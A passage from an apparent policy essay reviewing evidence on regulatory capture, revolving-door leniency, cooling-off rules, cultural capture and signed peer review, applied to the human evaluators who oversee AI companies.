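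Directors who sat on many boards held the network together. Someone who sits on two boards links one pair of companies, but someone who sits on ten links 45 pairs. In the 1980s, a member of this inner circle might sponsor a promising new director for more seats while nudging him towards suitable corporate and political views. By the 2010s, the inner circle was gone, and a new director was very unlikely to meet such a sponsor on the board.

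Chu and Davis analysed more than 27,000 directors on almost 2,500 boards between 1997 and 2010, and traced the change to recruitment. For most of the twentieth century, holding many board seats helped a director get more. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, companies began to see such directors as overstretched, and nobody replaced the old inner circle when it retired. From 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from anyone on more than six boards. The rule applied to fewer than ten people, but it showed how far opinion had moved.

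Chu and Davis concluded that three classic findings about the network no longer held: those on how directors rose into the elite, how business leaders formed common political views, and how practices spread between companies. Social distancing, which was not among the three, can still happen to anyone who serves on two boards, but news of a director's behaviour can now travel between boardrooms by fewer routes. Westphal and Khanna's results may therefore fit today's American boards poorly but still fit a small field in which most people know each other.

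The episode also supports Levit and Malenko's view that what counts as a good reputation in a market can change. Companies had valued well-connected directors for most of a century, but stopped favoring them within a few years of a scandal. A serious accident at an AI company might similarly improve oversight by changing the kind of evaluator that labs want to hire.

### What insiders are worth on a board

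The last premise weighs the harm from softening against the value of insiders' expertise. Studies of directors measure the softening better than they measure the expertise. Jiang and colleagues found that chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely to dissent, presumably because they sympathised with managers. Former officials were the next least likely, followed by other executives. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as a shared employer, university or home province, also dissented less. More years of board service in the same industry made no measurable difference.

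These results are evidence against appointing people who have done the same job as the managers they will oversee. But a vote shows whether a director was willing to object, and is only weak evidence of who understood the proposal best. An executive who votes in favour may be protecting a fellow executive, or may have correctly judged the plan sound. Researchers would need to know how the proposals turned out to distinguish between these explanations.

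Other evidence on executives is mixed. Du and colleagues found that companies with critical opinions had more independent directors with executive experience than companies with clean opinions, but this simple comparison doesn't show that those directors caused the criticism. They also cite research by Fahlenbrach and colleagues, which found that such directors had no effect on a company's performance, its decisions or its managers' pay, so executives' expertise does not obviously make up for their leniency.

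This conclusion does not transfer directly to AI, because technical knowledge probably matters more for an AI overseer than for a company director. Many of the disputed proposals in China concerned takeovers, deals with related companies, accounting, or the appointment of managers. A lawyer who does not know how a company makes its products can often still see that it should not guarantee its owner's debts. Far fewer outsiders could tell whether a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model had measured what the developer said it did.

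## The revolving door and officials' decisions

A company director casts one vote among several, but a patent examiner or government lawyer often has more say over a case and may soon apply for a job with the people it affects. Studies of the revolving door can therefore test whether overseers foresee the industry's reaction and soften their findings. Some found favouritism towards future employers, while others found that the officials who left for industry had been the stricter ones. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on staff leaving the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inconclusive.

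### Two predictions

Barney Frank, a former US congressman, told the Wall Street Journal that people who hope to work for a company they are rating can't be expected to criticise it. Kempf (2019) quotes the remark in *The Job Rating Game* as an example of a common explanation for inflated credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Economists call this the *quid pro quo* or *rent-seeking* hypothesis, though it doesn't require a bargain, because an official may simply avoid annoying someone whose favour she will soon want.

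The rival prediction, which economists call the *human capital* or *schooling* hypothesis, is that ambition makes officials stricter. A firm that deals with a regulator wants people who know the rules thoroughly, and an official can gain and demonstrate that knowledge by doing her current job well. The hypothesis applies Holmström's model of career concerns to an employer who values rigour.

Which prediction is right depends on why firms hire former officials, as deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* If firms want expertise, officials have a reason to develop it, and enforcement improves. If firms want contacts at the agency, officials have a reason to spend their time networking, or to go easy on cases. Even when a government job teaches nothing that firms need, officials can show firms their ability through tough enforcement.

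Strictness of this kind is not always good for the public. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out that, under the schooling hypothesis, regulators might favour needlessly complex rules because complexity raises the market value of the few people who understand them.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence that the revolving door softens officials' decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

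Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimate adjusts for how lenient each examiner and how successful each firm was in general. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each narrow technical field, so examiners could not have produced the difference by picking easy applications from firms they liked.

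Several tests by Tabakovic and Wollmann make it unlikely that examiners simply came to admire firms that happened to send them good applications, and so both approved the applications and applied for jobs there. Examiners were also more lenient to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They approved these firms' applications about 5 percentage points more often, over half the eventual employer's advantage. The favouritism averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers added few jobs, and 16 points in years of strong growth.

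Another test used the locations of examiners' universities. Examiners tend to take jobs near where they studied, and they chose where to study before they reviewed any applications. Those who later left the office had granted more patents to firms near their old university, but those who stayed had not, so local loyalty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The leniency also lowered the quality of the patents. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a rough measure of an invention's importance. But the other patents these examiners granted received about 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. These examiners may have been better than average at the job except when a possible employer was involved, although Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from comparing different examiners.

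Examiners had the opportunity to be lenient because the required approval from their supervisors was mostly a formality. They also had a reason to be, since the cover page of each letter to a law firm showed the examiner's name and the firm therefore knew whom to thank or blame for the decision.

### Rating analysts and investment banks

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, so their analysts resemble outside AI auditors more closely than patent examiners do. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, they found that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according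 to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

Kempf studied a different part of the business and found support for both predictions. Her data run from 2000 to 2009 and cover 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings of securities that investment banks had assembled from loans and other assets. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank that sold securities rated by Moody's. Kempf judged an analyst's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected the analyst's original ratings. A separate team made those corrections, so analysts could not directly protect their own records.

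An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of these banks, an increase of 78%. Ability alone could explain this, so Kempf also looked at how accuracy changed with an analyst's chances of a bank job. Those chances rose when banks were hiring more people, and when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year left for banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, apparently because the prospect of leaving made analysts work harder.

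But analysts who rated one bank's securities optimistically became more likely to get a job at that bank, even though general optimism didn't improve their chances. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kempf also found that during their last year at Moody's, analysts became less accurate about the securities of the bank they were about to join.

Kempf compared analysts with colleagues at Moody's who were rating similar securities at the same time, so her results can't show whether all of them were lenient, for instance because banks paid Moody's for the ratings. The analysts whom banks hired were more accurate than their colleagues, but they could still have been too generous.

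### Prosecutors and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues collected the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. In cases where the SEC won damages, these lawyers had won more than their colleagues, but they were no more likely to bring in criminal prosecutors or to charge the chief executive.

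Differences were clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, which have the most to gain from a former official's knowledge or connections. When a lawyer joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in this work, damages in the lawyer's past cases were 28% higher than for a lawyer who joined a typical firm. Those cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Abler lawyers may simply have won more and received better offers, but the results held when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

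They also found some signs of softening. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms had weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, near senior SEC officials, or if their next firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, connections might have been worth more than skill.

A more serious gap is that the study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. A lawyer could favour a company most safely by never charging it, and the SEC doesn't publish investigations that end without charges. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases that had attracted heavy press coverage, where the SEC had less freedom to do nothing, and found no extra leniency. However, most of the lawyers in the sample probably worked in the trial unit, which takes over after the decision to sue, so the study provides little evidence about the staff who choose whom to pursue.

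ProMarket reports that lawyers don't move between the SEC and firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, even though the work is similar and can be very lucrative. SEC lawyers who want private legal work therefore depend heavily on firms that defend companies, and those firms still hired the strict ones. So an overseer can depend on one community without being soft on it, provided that the community rewards rigour.

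Law firms that defend clients against the SEC may have an unusual reason to hire its tough lawyers. A firm loses little when an SEC lawyer beats another firm's client, and fear of the SEC brings it business. An AI company, however, may be hiring a former evaluator whose report forced it to delay a product. It might value her skill just as highly and still resent the delay.

Bank regulators also moved to industry more often when enforcement was heavy. Lucca and colleagues gathered about 35,000 career histories from a professional networking site and compared job moves with the number of severe penalties that regulators imposed in each state and year. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left for the private sector during strict periods, but more did. This is weak evidence about individuals, because banks also need more people who understand the rules when enforcement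 is heavy, so a strict period could help even a lenient examiner find a job. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence somewhat naive.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) uses data on executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015 to examine what firms gain by hiring former regulators. In the quarter after such a hire, a firm's firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of the average, and the firm tended to borrow less. These results are more consistent with firms hiring former regulators for help managing risk than for protection. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after a hire. They could see only published penalties, so they conclude that if regulators were trading favours for jobs, they weren't doing so flagrantly.

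Recent work on a larger scale also supports the expertise explanation. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the regulator's knowledge. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved between government and industry had issued more enforcement actions than those who did not, and had overseen more rules and more complex ones. This could be because they were more rigorous, or because such officials tend to get the most demanding posts.

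### How ambition can make the same person strict and lenient

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues compared officials who left with officials who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared an examiner's treatment of her future employer with her treatment of other applicants. A person can be stricter than her colleagues in general and still be lenient toward one firm. The analysts Kempf studied seem to have done this, and perhaps the patent examiners did too.

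In these studies, officials are more lenient mainly where a decision benefits one identifiable employer and other people can't easily check it. For example, a weak patent looks much like a strong one until years later. Strictness helps an official's career where many employers can see her skill, as they can when an SEC lawyer wins large damages in public. This explanation fits the results well, but nobody designed these studies to test it. The patent evidence also complicates it, since examiners favoured firms that never hired them. Apparently, leniency can extend to every firm that an official thinks might offer her a job.

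CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that the effects differ by agency. Ambition can improve an overseer's work on every firm but damages it only on the firms she wants to join, so equally ambitious staff could improve oversight at an agency that oversees thousands of firms and weaken it at one that oversees five.

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator who doesn't want a job at any AI company finds and reports 60% of serious flaws. If she hoped to join one of the companies, she would work harder and report 70% of serious flaws at the others, but only 40% at that one. Her overall rate would rise to 68.5% if that company made up a twentieth of her work, but fall to 55% if it made up half. With these numbers, ambition lowers her overall rate once the company she hopes to join makes up more than a third of her work.

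Since only a few companies build frontier AI, a favoured company could easily exceed that share. If the evaluator would gladly work for any of them, she might be lenient towards them all.

### Whether cooling-off periods work

The obvious remedy is to make officials wait before they can use their connections in a new job. The best evidence on this comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which uses a pay threshold in US law. For one year after leaving, senior federal employees whose basic pay reaches the threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer, or represent or advise foreign entities. They can still take the job and give advice behind the scenes. Officials who expect to want a job in industry therefore have a reason to keep their pay just below the threshold.

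Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the records of 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021, and found unusual clusters of salaries just below the threshold for the restrictions at 33 of 166 agencies. From this pattern, they estimate that about half the staff of those 33 agencies would give up some pay to avoid the restrictions, and that the sacrifice could reach about $6,400 a year. But of the employees at those agencies whom they could track individually, only 4.3% ever earned within $5,000 below the threshold.

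The SEC provided a check on this interpretation, because its staff were exempt from the restrictions until 2014. A cluster formed there only after the exemption ended. Across the government, people who had been just below the threshold were more likely to leave, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists.

The end of the exemption also allowed a rare test of how people still in government behave. Kalmenovitz and colleagues followed 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold at some time between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, lawyers just above and below the threshold enforced the law about equally. Afterwards, those above had less to gain from leaving and, as the softening premise predicts, became more active than those below. They were more likely to allege fraud, ask courts to freeze defendants' assets, and file cases that the defendants contested.

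The mix of people on each side of the threshold also changed, as the share of these lawyers below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% after it. The few who remained above may have been lawyers who had never much wanted to leave and were already stricter. In that case, the result would still link ambition to leniency, but it would not show that the restriction made anyone stricter.

Congressional staff have also avoided a cooling-off rule in this way. In 2007, Congress imposed a one-year limit on lobbying by former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff then kept their pay below that level. According to a summary by PoliSciData, those who did so were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists, and brought in more revenue at the start of their new careers. A study by Cain and Drutman, as described by Kalmenovitz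 and colleagues, found that the law reduced the share of covered staff who became lobbyists, but that demand for staff it didn't cover rose.

Rules without a pay threshold have a mixed record as well. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research by Law and Long, which found that restricting the later jobs of state commissioners who regulate electricity prices lowered industrial prices for a while but had no effect on household or commercial prices. Commissioners under these rules also served shorter terms and struggled to find private-sector work. Strickland found that longer cooling-off periods didn't significantly reduce state lawmakers' moves into lobbying.

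Longer bans could also discourage good candidates. Federal employees just below the threshold received nearly 30% more promotions and 22% higher bonuses than comparable colleagues, so the people most interested in leaving seem to be among the ablest. Using a model, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the federal restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and that supply by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because people can avoid the restriction by staying below the threshold. The economists suggest that better internal supervision might achieve more.

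Kempf expects that barring analysts only from firms they had recently rated would preserve more of their incentive to work hard than a general ban would. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, likewise argue that a conditional restriction can limit capture without closing every good career to skilled regulators. In AI, though, a narrow ban would be almost as restrictive as a general one for somebody who had recently evaluated all the leading companies.

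Cooling-off rules also don't address the loyalties that officials bring with them. The rules usually last a year or two and cover only direct ties, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, which draws on a 2026 study of SEC staff who review company filings. Professional loyalties can last longer and extend beyond direct ties, although they weaken as former industry employees gain experience in government. But deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference in results between SEC lawyers who came from private firms and those who did not.

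### What job moves reveal about esteem

Nearly all these researchers identified ambitious officials by the jobs they later took. This method misses an official who went easy on a firm for years but never received an offer. It also counts an official as ambitious even if she never thought about leaving until an employer contacted her. Both errors tend to hide differences between ambitious officials and everyone else. The method could also exaggerate those differences because, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues note, firms may hire officials who already shared their views, and whose leniency had nothing to do with hopes of a job.

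The researchers also did not measure what employers thought of the officials. They inferred approval from job offers, but a bank can hire an examiner it dislikes because it needs her knowledge, or admire one it has no vacancy for. The patent study comes closest to measuring a wish for approval, since examiners favoured nearby firms that never hired them, but even there the likely motive was a job. Officials who want invitations, introductions or the respect of people in the industry may never change employer. The tenured professor described earlier, who advises a public body and cares what lab researchers think of his papers, would appear in these studies only as someone who stayed in his job.

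## Shared identity without a job offer

A bank regulator who doesn't want to work for a bank may still see things as bankers do, because she trained with them, admires them and talks to them every week. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, called this *cultural capture*. The industry shapes what its regulators believe through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions, without paying them or offering them jobs. If cultural capture is common, oversight could be weak even if nobody's career depended on the industry.

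In the worked example given earlier, ambition raises the probability of danger at which an overseer is willing to report, while cultural capture lowers her estimate of how likely the danger is. An overseer who cared nothing for the industry's esteem reported any danger she thought at least 14% likely. But if she trusts the company, she might put a danger at 10% when the same evidence would persuade an outsider that it was 30% likely. She would then stay silent, although she has nothing to gain by it.

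### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak wanted to explain why US regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis. Many officials moved between government and banking, but many also seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. He proposed that identity, status and relationships made this belief easier to adopt.

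People tend to trust members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. Before the crisis, none of the four main federal bank regulators had protecting consumers as its primary task, so people rarely joined them for that purpose. Staff could more easily see themselves as guardians of an efficient financial system, or identify with bankers. This outlook survived the crisis. In 2010, a bank regulator told an executive at a large financial company, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the regulator for one of the visiting staff who were setting up a new consumer agency.

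High status also makes people more persuasive, even on subjects unrelated to the reason for their status. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they had the support of famous economists. Regulators had to decide, for example, whether banks could use their own statistical models of possible losses to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules were crude, while the new theory was untested but had eminent supporters. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had a sensible reason to defer to experts, but Kwak argues that agreeing with cutting-edge theory also carried prestige.

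Relationships matter because people care what those they meet regularly think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that the speed of the colleagues sitting behind them, who could watch them work, influenced them only if they often shared shifts. Kwak argues that financial regulators moved in the same social circles as bankers and their lawyers, and had fewer ties to consumer groups. His best figure dates from after the crisis, in early 2011, when the head of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months.

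Some testimony also comes from inside a regulator. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it supervised banks. According to ProMarket, he reported that a number of people thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks and so had pursued problems less forcefully.

The experiments make Kwak's mechanisms plausible, and the anecdotes suggest that they operate among regulators, but neither measures how much they changed any decision. Kwak accepts that in most cases no one will be able to prove that cultural capture was decisive. The patent examiners in the previous section are a reason for caution, because local loyalty alone did not seem to make them lenient, although sharing a town with a law firm is a much weaker bond than sharing a profession.

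Researchers do not agree on what cultural capture means. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms, which they condensed into five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. They define cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs and behaviour into line with those of the firms they regulate, and that also marginalise other viewpoints. The second part of the definition is useful because an observer could look for it, and the review offers 33 behavioural indicators for this purpose. According to *Why Cultural Capture Demands a Rethink of Regulatory Basics* (Mishra, 2025), one sign is that regulators begin to call the firms they supervise "clients".

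### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure identification directly. They sent an anonymous survey to the staff who supervise financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. These supervisors had worked in the financial sector for an average of 4.9 years before joining.

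In the survey, supervisors rated how far they agreed with six statements, such as that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, or that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2 out of 7, so the typical supervisor did not feel strongly part of the sector. Supervisors who had worked in the sector longer identified with it somewhat more.

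Supervisors also rated their own job performance as they thought their boss would. Those who identified more with the sector rated themselves slightly lower, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of identification. The link was not significant among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession.

The negative link between identifying with the financial sector and performance appears only after adjusting for how strongly supervisors identify with their own profession. The simple correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, and those who did tended to receive higher ratings.

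A more serious limitation is that the performance questions measured whether supervisors completed their duties, not whether they were lenient. Someone who had fully adopted the banks' outlook might complete every duty and honestly expect an excellent rating. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan couldn't compare the answers with managers' ratings of each person or with decisions about banks. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people bring an industry identity into government than that this identity makes them worse at overseeing the industry.

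### Auditors who believe they are impartial

Self-interest can also distort people's judgement without their noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this *moral seduction* in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and used it to explain failures in the auditing of American companies. They theorised that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

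Company accounts leave plenty of room for this because they rely on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. An auditor who hopes the accounts are sound may accept a reassuring estimate quickly and examine a worrying one at length. Each decision may be defensible, but over several years these decisions can add up to a large bias without the auditor ever deciding to mislead anyone.

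*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with someone who had a stake in the answer easily swayed participants' judgements, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

That consistency separates moral seduction from the softening described in the five premises. An overseer who softens a report to protect her career knows that the danger is worse than she has written. Promising her anonymity might bring out the truth, but it would not change what an overseer writes if she believes her own report.

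But auditing involves material interest as well as shared identity. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out, the companies that auditors check also hire, pay and fire them. The auditing research mainly shows that a material interest can influence people by shaping what they sincerely believe. Kwak similarly argues that a regulator who might benefit from siding with banks will find it more comfortable to believe that this also helps ordinary people. Ambition and cultural capture may therefore be hard to separate, even within one person.

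Nelson, who was not persuaded that auditing needed urgent reform, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They also doubted milder remedies. According to Martin's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, investors can't accurately allow for a conflict of interest when an auditor discloses it, and disclosure might make the auditor more biased. Stricter accounting standards may not help much either, because a little ambiguity is enough to bias an auditor's judgement.

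### Japan's nuclear village

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the utility TEPCO. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission to investigate. Its ten members included doctors, lawyers, a seismologist and a journalist, and held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In 2012, the commission concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had amounted to regulatory capture.

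Japanese critics call the country's nuclear establishment the "nuclear village". It included utilities, manufacturers, officials and academics, and careers in these groups overlapped. NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and retired officials from that ministry took posts at utilities. University engineers advised the government on safety and trained the utilities' future staff.

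*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan) describes several safety measures that the regulators let go undone. After Japan revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that the plant needed reinforcing. NISA left it to TEPCO to act, and by the time of the accident TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on reactors 1 to 3. Both had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions.

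A second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told utilities they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, because it was unlikely and other protections existed. It then asked the utilities to write the justification for this decision.

The inquiry found that regulators were so committed to the idea that nuclear plants were safe that they were reluctant to make new rules. This fits cultural capture well, since a strict new rule would have implied that the existing plants were not safe enough. But TEPCO also resisted new rules because they might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Beliefs, careers and government policy all favoured delay, so the case can't show what effect shared identity would have had alone.

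Accounts of the inquiry also differ on what "culture" means. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, the commission singled out Japanese culture itself rather than any organisation. But in the conclusions quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and traces the root causes to organisational and regulatory systems. The second explanation is more useful because it might explain why one Japanese regulator is more lenient than another, which a shared national culture can't. The more lenient regulator might, for example, sit inside a ministry that promotes the industry.

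### Telling capture from honest agreement

Regulators sometimes agree with an industry because the industry is right, or because the evidence at the time was unclear. But cultural capture can seem to explain any lenient decision after the fact. After a disaster, someone can usually find a regulator who knew people in the industry and agreed with them, and the theory still fits if the regulator seems sincere. Mishra, for instance, attributes the 2008 crisis and the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse to cultural capture within a few paragraphs.

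Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, offer a way to test the claim by dividing cultural capture into steps that should each leave traces in the records. First, officials who share the industry's outlook fail to question what it tells them. Then they ignore or dismiss evidence from other people. Finally, they base their decision overwhelmingly on the industry's information, and the decision favours the industry at the public's expense. For each trace, a researcher asks whether capture would have to produce it and whether anything else could. It proves little if an official merely agrees with a company, but it is much harder to find another explanation when the official repeats the company's position as fact and dismisses contrary evidence without giving a reason.

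Heims and Moxon applied these tests to British decisions about Vioxx, a painkiller made by the American company Merck. About 400,000 people in Britain took it before Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Politicians and journalists soon called the case regulatory capture.

One of Merck's own trials had found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm. The British regulator largely accepted this explanation and, like Merck, gave more weight to randomised trials than to observational studies. But medical researchers generally prefer randomised trials, so this shared preference was not necessarily a sign of Merck's influence. The regulator also pressed Merck for data, repeatedly considered that the company might be wrong, and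 strengthened the warnings on the label in 2002, largely because of independent studies. Heims and Moxon concluded from the records that cultural capture had been limited.

One of their findings deserves more weight than they give it. The regulator questioned observational studies less when they supported Merck's explanation than when they suggested that Vioxx was dangerous. A shared scientific standard would explain why officials distrusted all observational studies, but not why they distrusted those that suggested danger more. Comparing how officials treat equally strong evidence on each side is probably the best test for cultural capture, although it requires detailed records of their reasoning.

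In *The limits of regulatory capture*, Heims (2025) later reached a similar view of Britain's payment protection insurance mis-selling scandal. Heims argues that people invoke capture too easily to explain regulatory failure. Industry influence explained the regulator's approach only when combined with the regulator's concern for its reputation and its organisational blind spots.

An experiment could test for bias more cleanly than old records can. Researchers could give AI evaluators identical evidence about a model, telling half of them that it came from the developer and the other half that it came from a critic. If evaluators who identified with the developer trusted the evidence more when told it came from the developer, the evidence could not explain the difference. Including some cases with known answers would show whether they were right to trust the developer. Repeating the experiment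 with people who had no prospect of an industry job would help separate the effect of identity from that of career ambition.

### What a ban on later jobs would leave in place

A ban on later industry jobs removes one reason to please a company, but it doesn't change where an overseer trained, whom she admires or who her friends are. Kwak notes that a regulator who sides with an industry out of self-interest would switch sides for a better offer. One who has adopted its ideas would not, so paying regulators more would not solve the problem either.

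Veltrop and de Haan expect cooling-off periods to do little to weaken identification with the financial sector, because people keep identifying with it after they leave. In their results, supervisors who had served longer identified with the sector slightly more. The study of SEC staff mentioned in the previous section suggested the opposite, that industry loyalties weaken with experience in government. The Dutch survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how anyone's loyalties changed over time.

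Kwak is more hopeful that tighter limits on the revolving door could weaken the bond between regulators and industry. If fewer officials became lobbyists, those still in government would have fewer friends who were lobbyists and would be less likely to imagine becoming lobbyists themselves. But the limits would work slowly, and mainly on people who had not yet absorbed the industry's outlook.

Other remedies would give overseers a competing identity. Veltrop and de Haan recommend training courses and professional associations for supervisors. In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak cited the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment and see their interests as opposed to industry's. He thought cultural capture was most likely in industries that are highly technical and that people see as the future, and that technology was both. But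 technology companies often have powerful opponents, such as the telecom firms that fought them over internet rules.

Kwak also suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds, appointing official devil's advocates and asking outside experts to review decisions. Outside criticism may achieve little if officials are free to ignore it. In 2005, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. A former Treasury secretary and Donald Kohn, then a Fed governor, criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy.

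## Scientific peer review and expert panels

Scientists who review papers and grant applications often judge people they know, cite or compete with, and those people may later review them. Like AI overseers, they usually come from the community they check because few outsiders understand the work. Journals can randomly choose which reviewers to name, to test whether reviewers are more lenient when the people they judge will know who they are. Researchers can also compare past grant decisions with how influential the work became. Science is therefore one of the few fields where researchers have measured both insiders' bias and the value of their knowledge.

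### Signing a review

Medical journals have traditionally shown reviewers the authors' names but withheld the reviewers' names from authors. A junior reviewer who signs a harsh review risks annoying a senior researcher who may later assess her work, much as the 28-year-old evaluator risks annoying a lab.

Trials of signed reviews come closest to an experiment on how exposure to peers' displeasure affects reviewers. Because these trials randomly assign which reviewers are identified to authors, differences in personality can't explain the results, though they might explain Westphal and Khanna's findings about directors.

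In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) described a trial on 125 papers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They invited two reviewers for each paper and randomly chose one to be named to the authors. Of those asked to be named, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. Being named made no difference to the quality of the reviews, which editors who didn't know which reviewers would be named scored at 3.09 and 3.06 out of 5 for the two groups. Named reviewers recommended publication somewhat more often, 56% of the time against 47%, but in such a small trial this could easily have been chance.

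In a later BMJ trial, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*) studied 471 reviewers who had agreed to review for a journal that gave their names to authors. They told about half of them that the signed review might also appear on the journal's website. These reviewers spent 25 minutes longer, but the quality of their reviews and their recommendations hardly changed. However, 55% of the people the journal approached had declined to take part. Many said they were too busy, but the trial may have left out the people who most feared exposure.

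Signing made a clearer difference in a trial at a British psychiatry journal, one of seven that Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) brought together in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. About three-quarters of the journal's reviewers agreed to sign if asked, and their reviews were then randomly assigned to be signed or unsigned. Reviewers recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews, compared with 33% of unsigned ones. Signed reviews were also more courteous, took longer to write and scored slightly higher for quality. Reviews by people who refused to take part were worse than both the signed and unsigned ones, so losing such reviewers may do a journal little harm.

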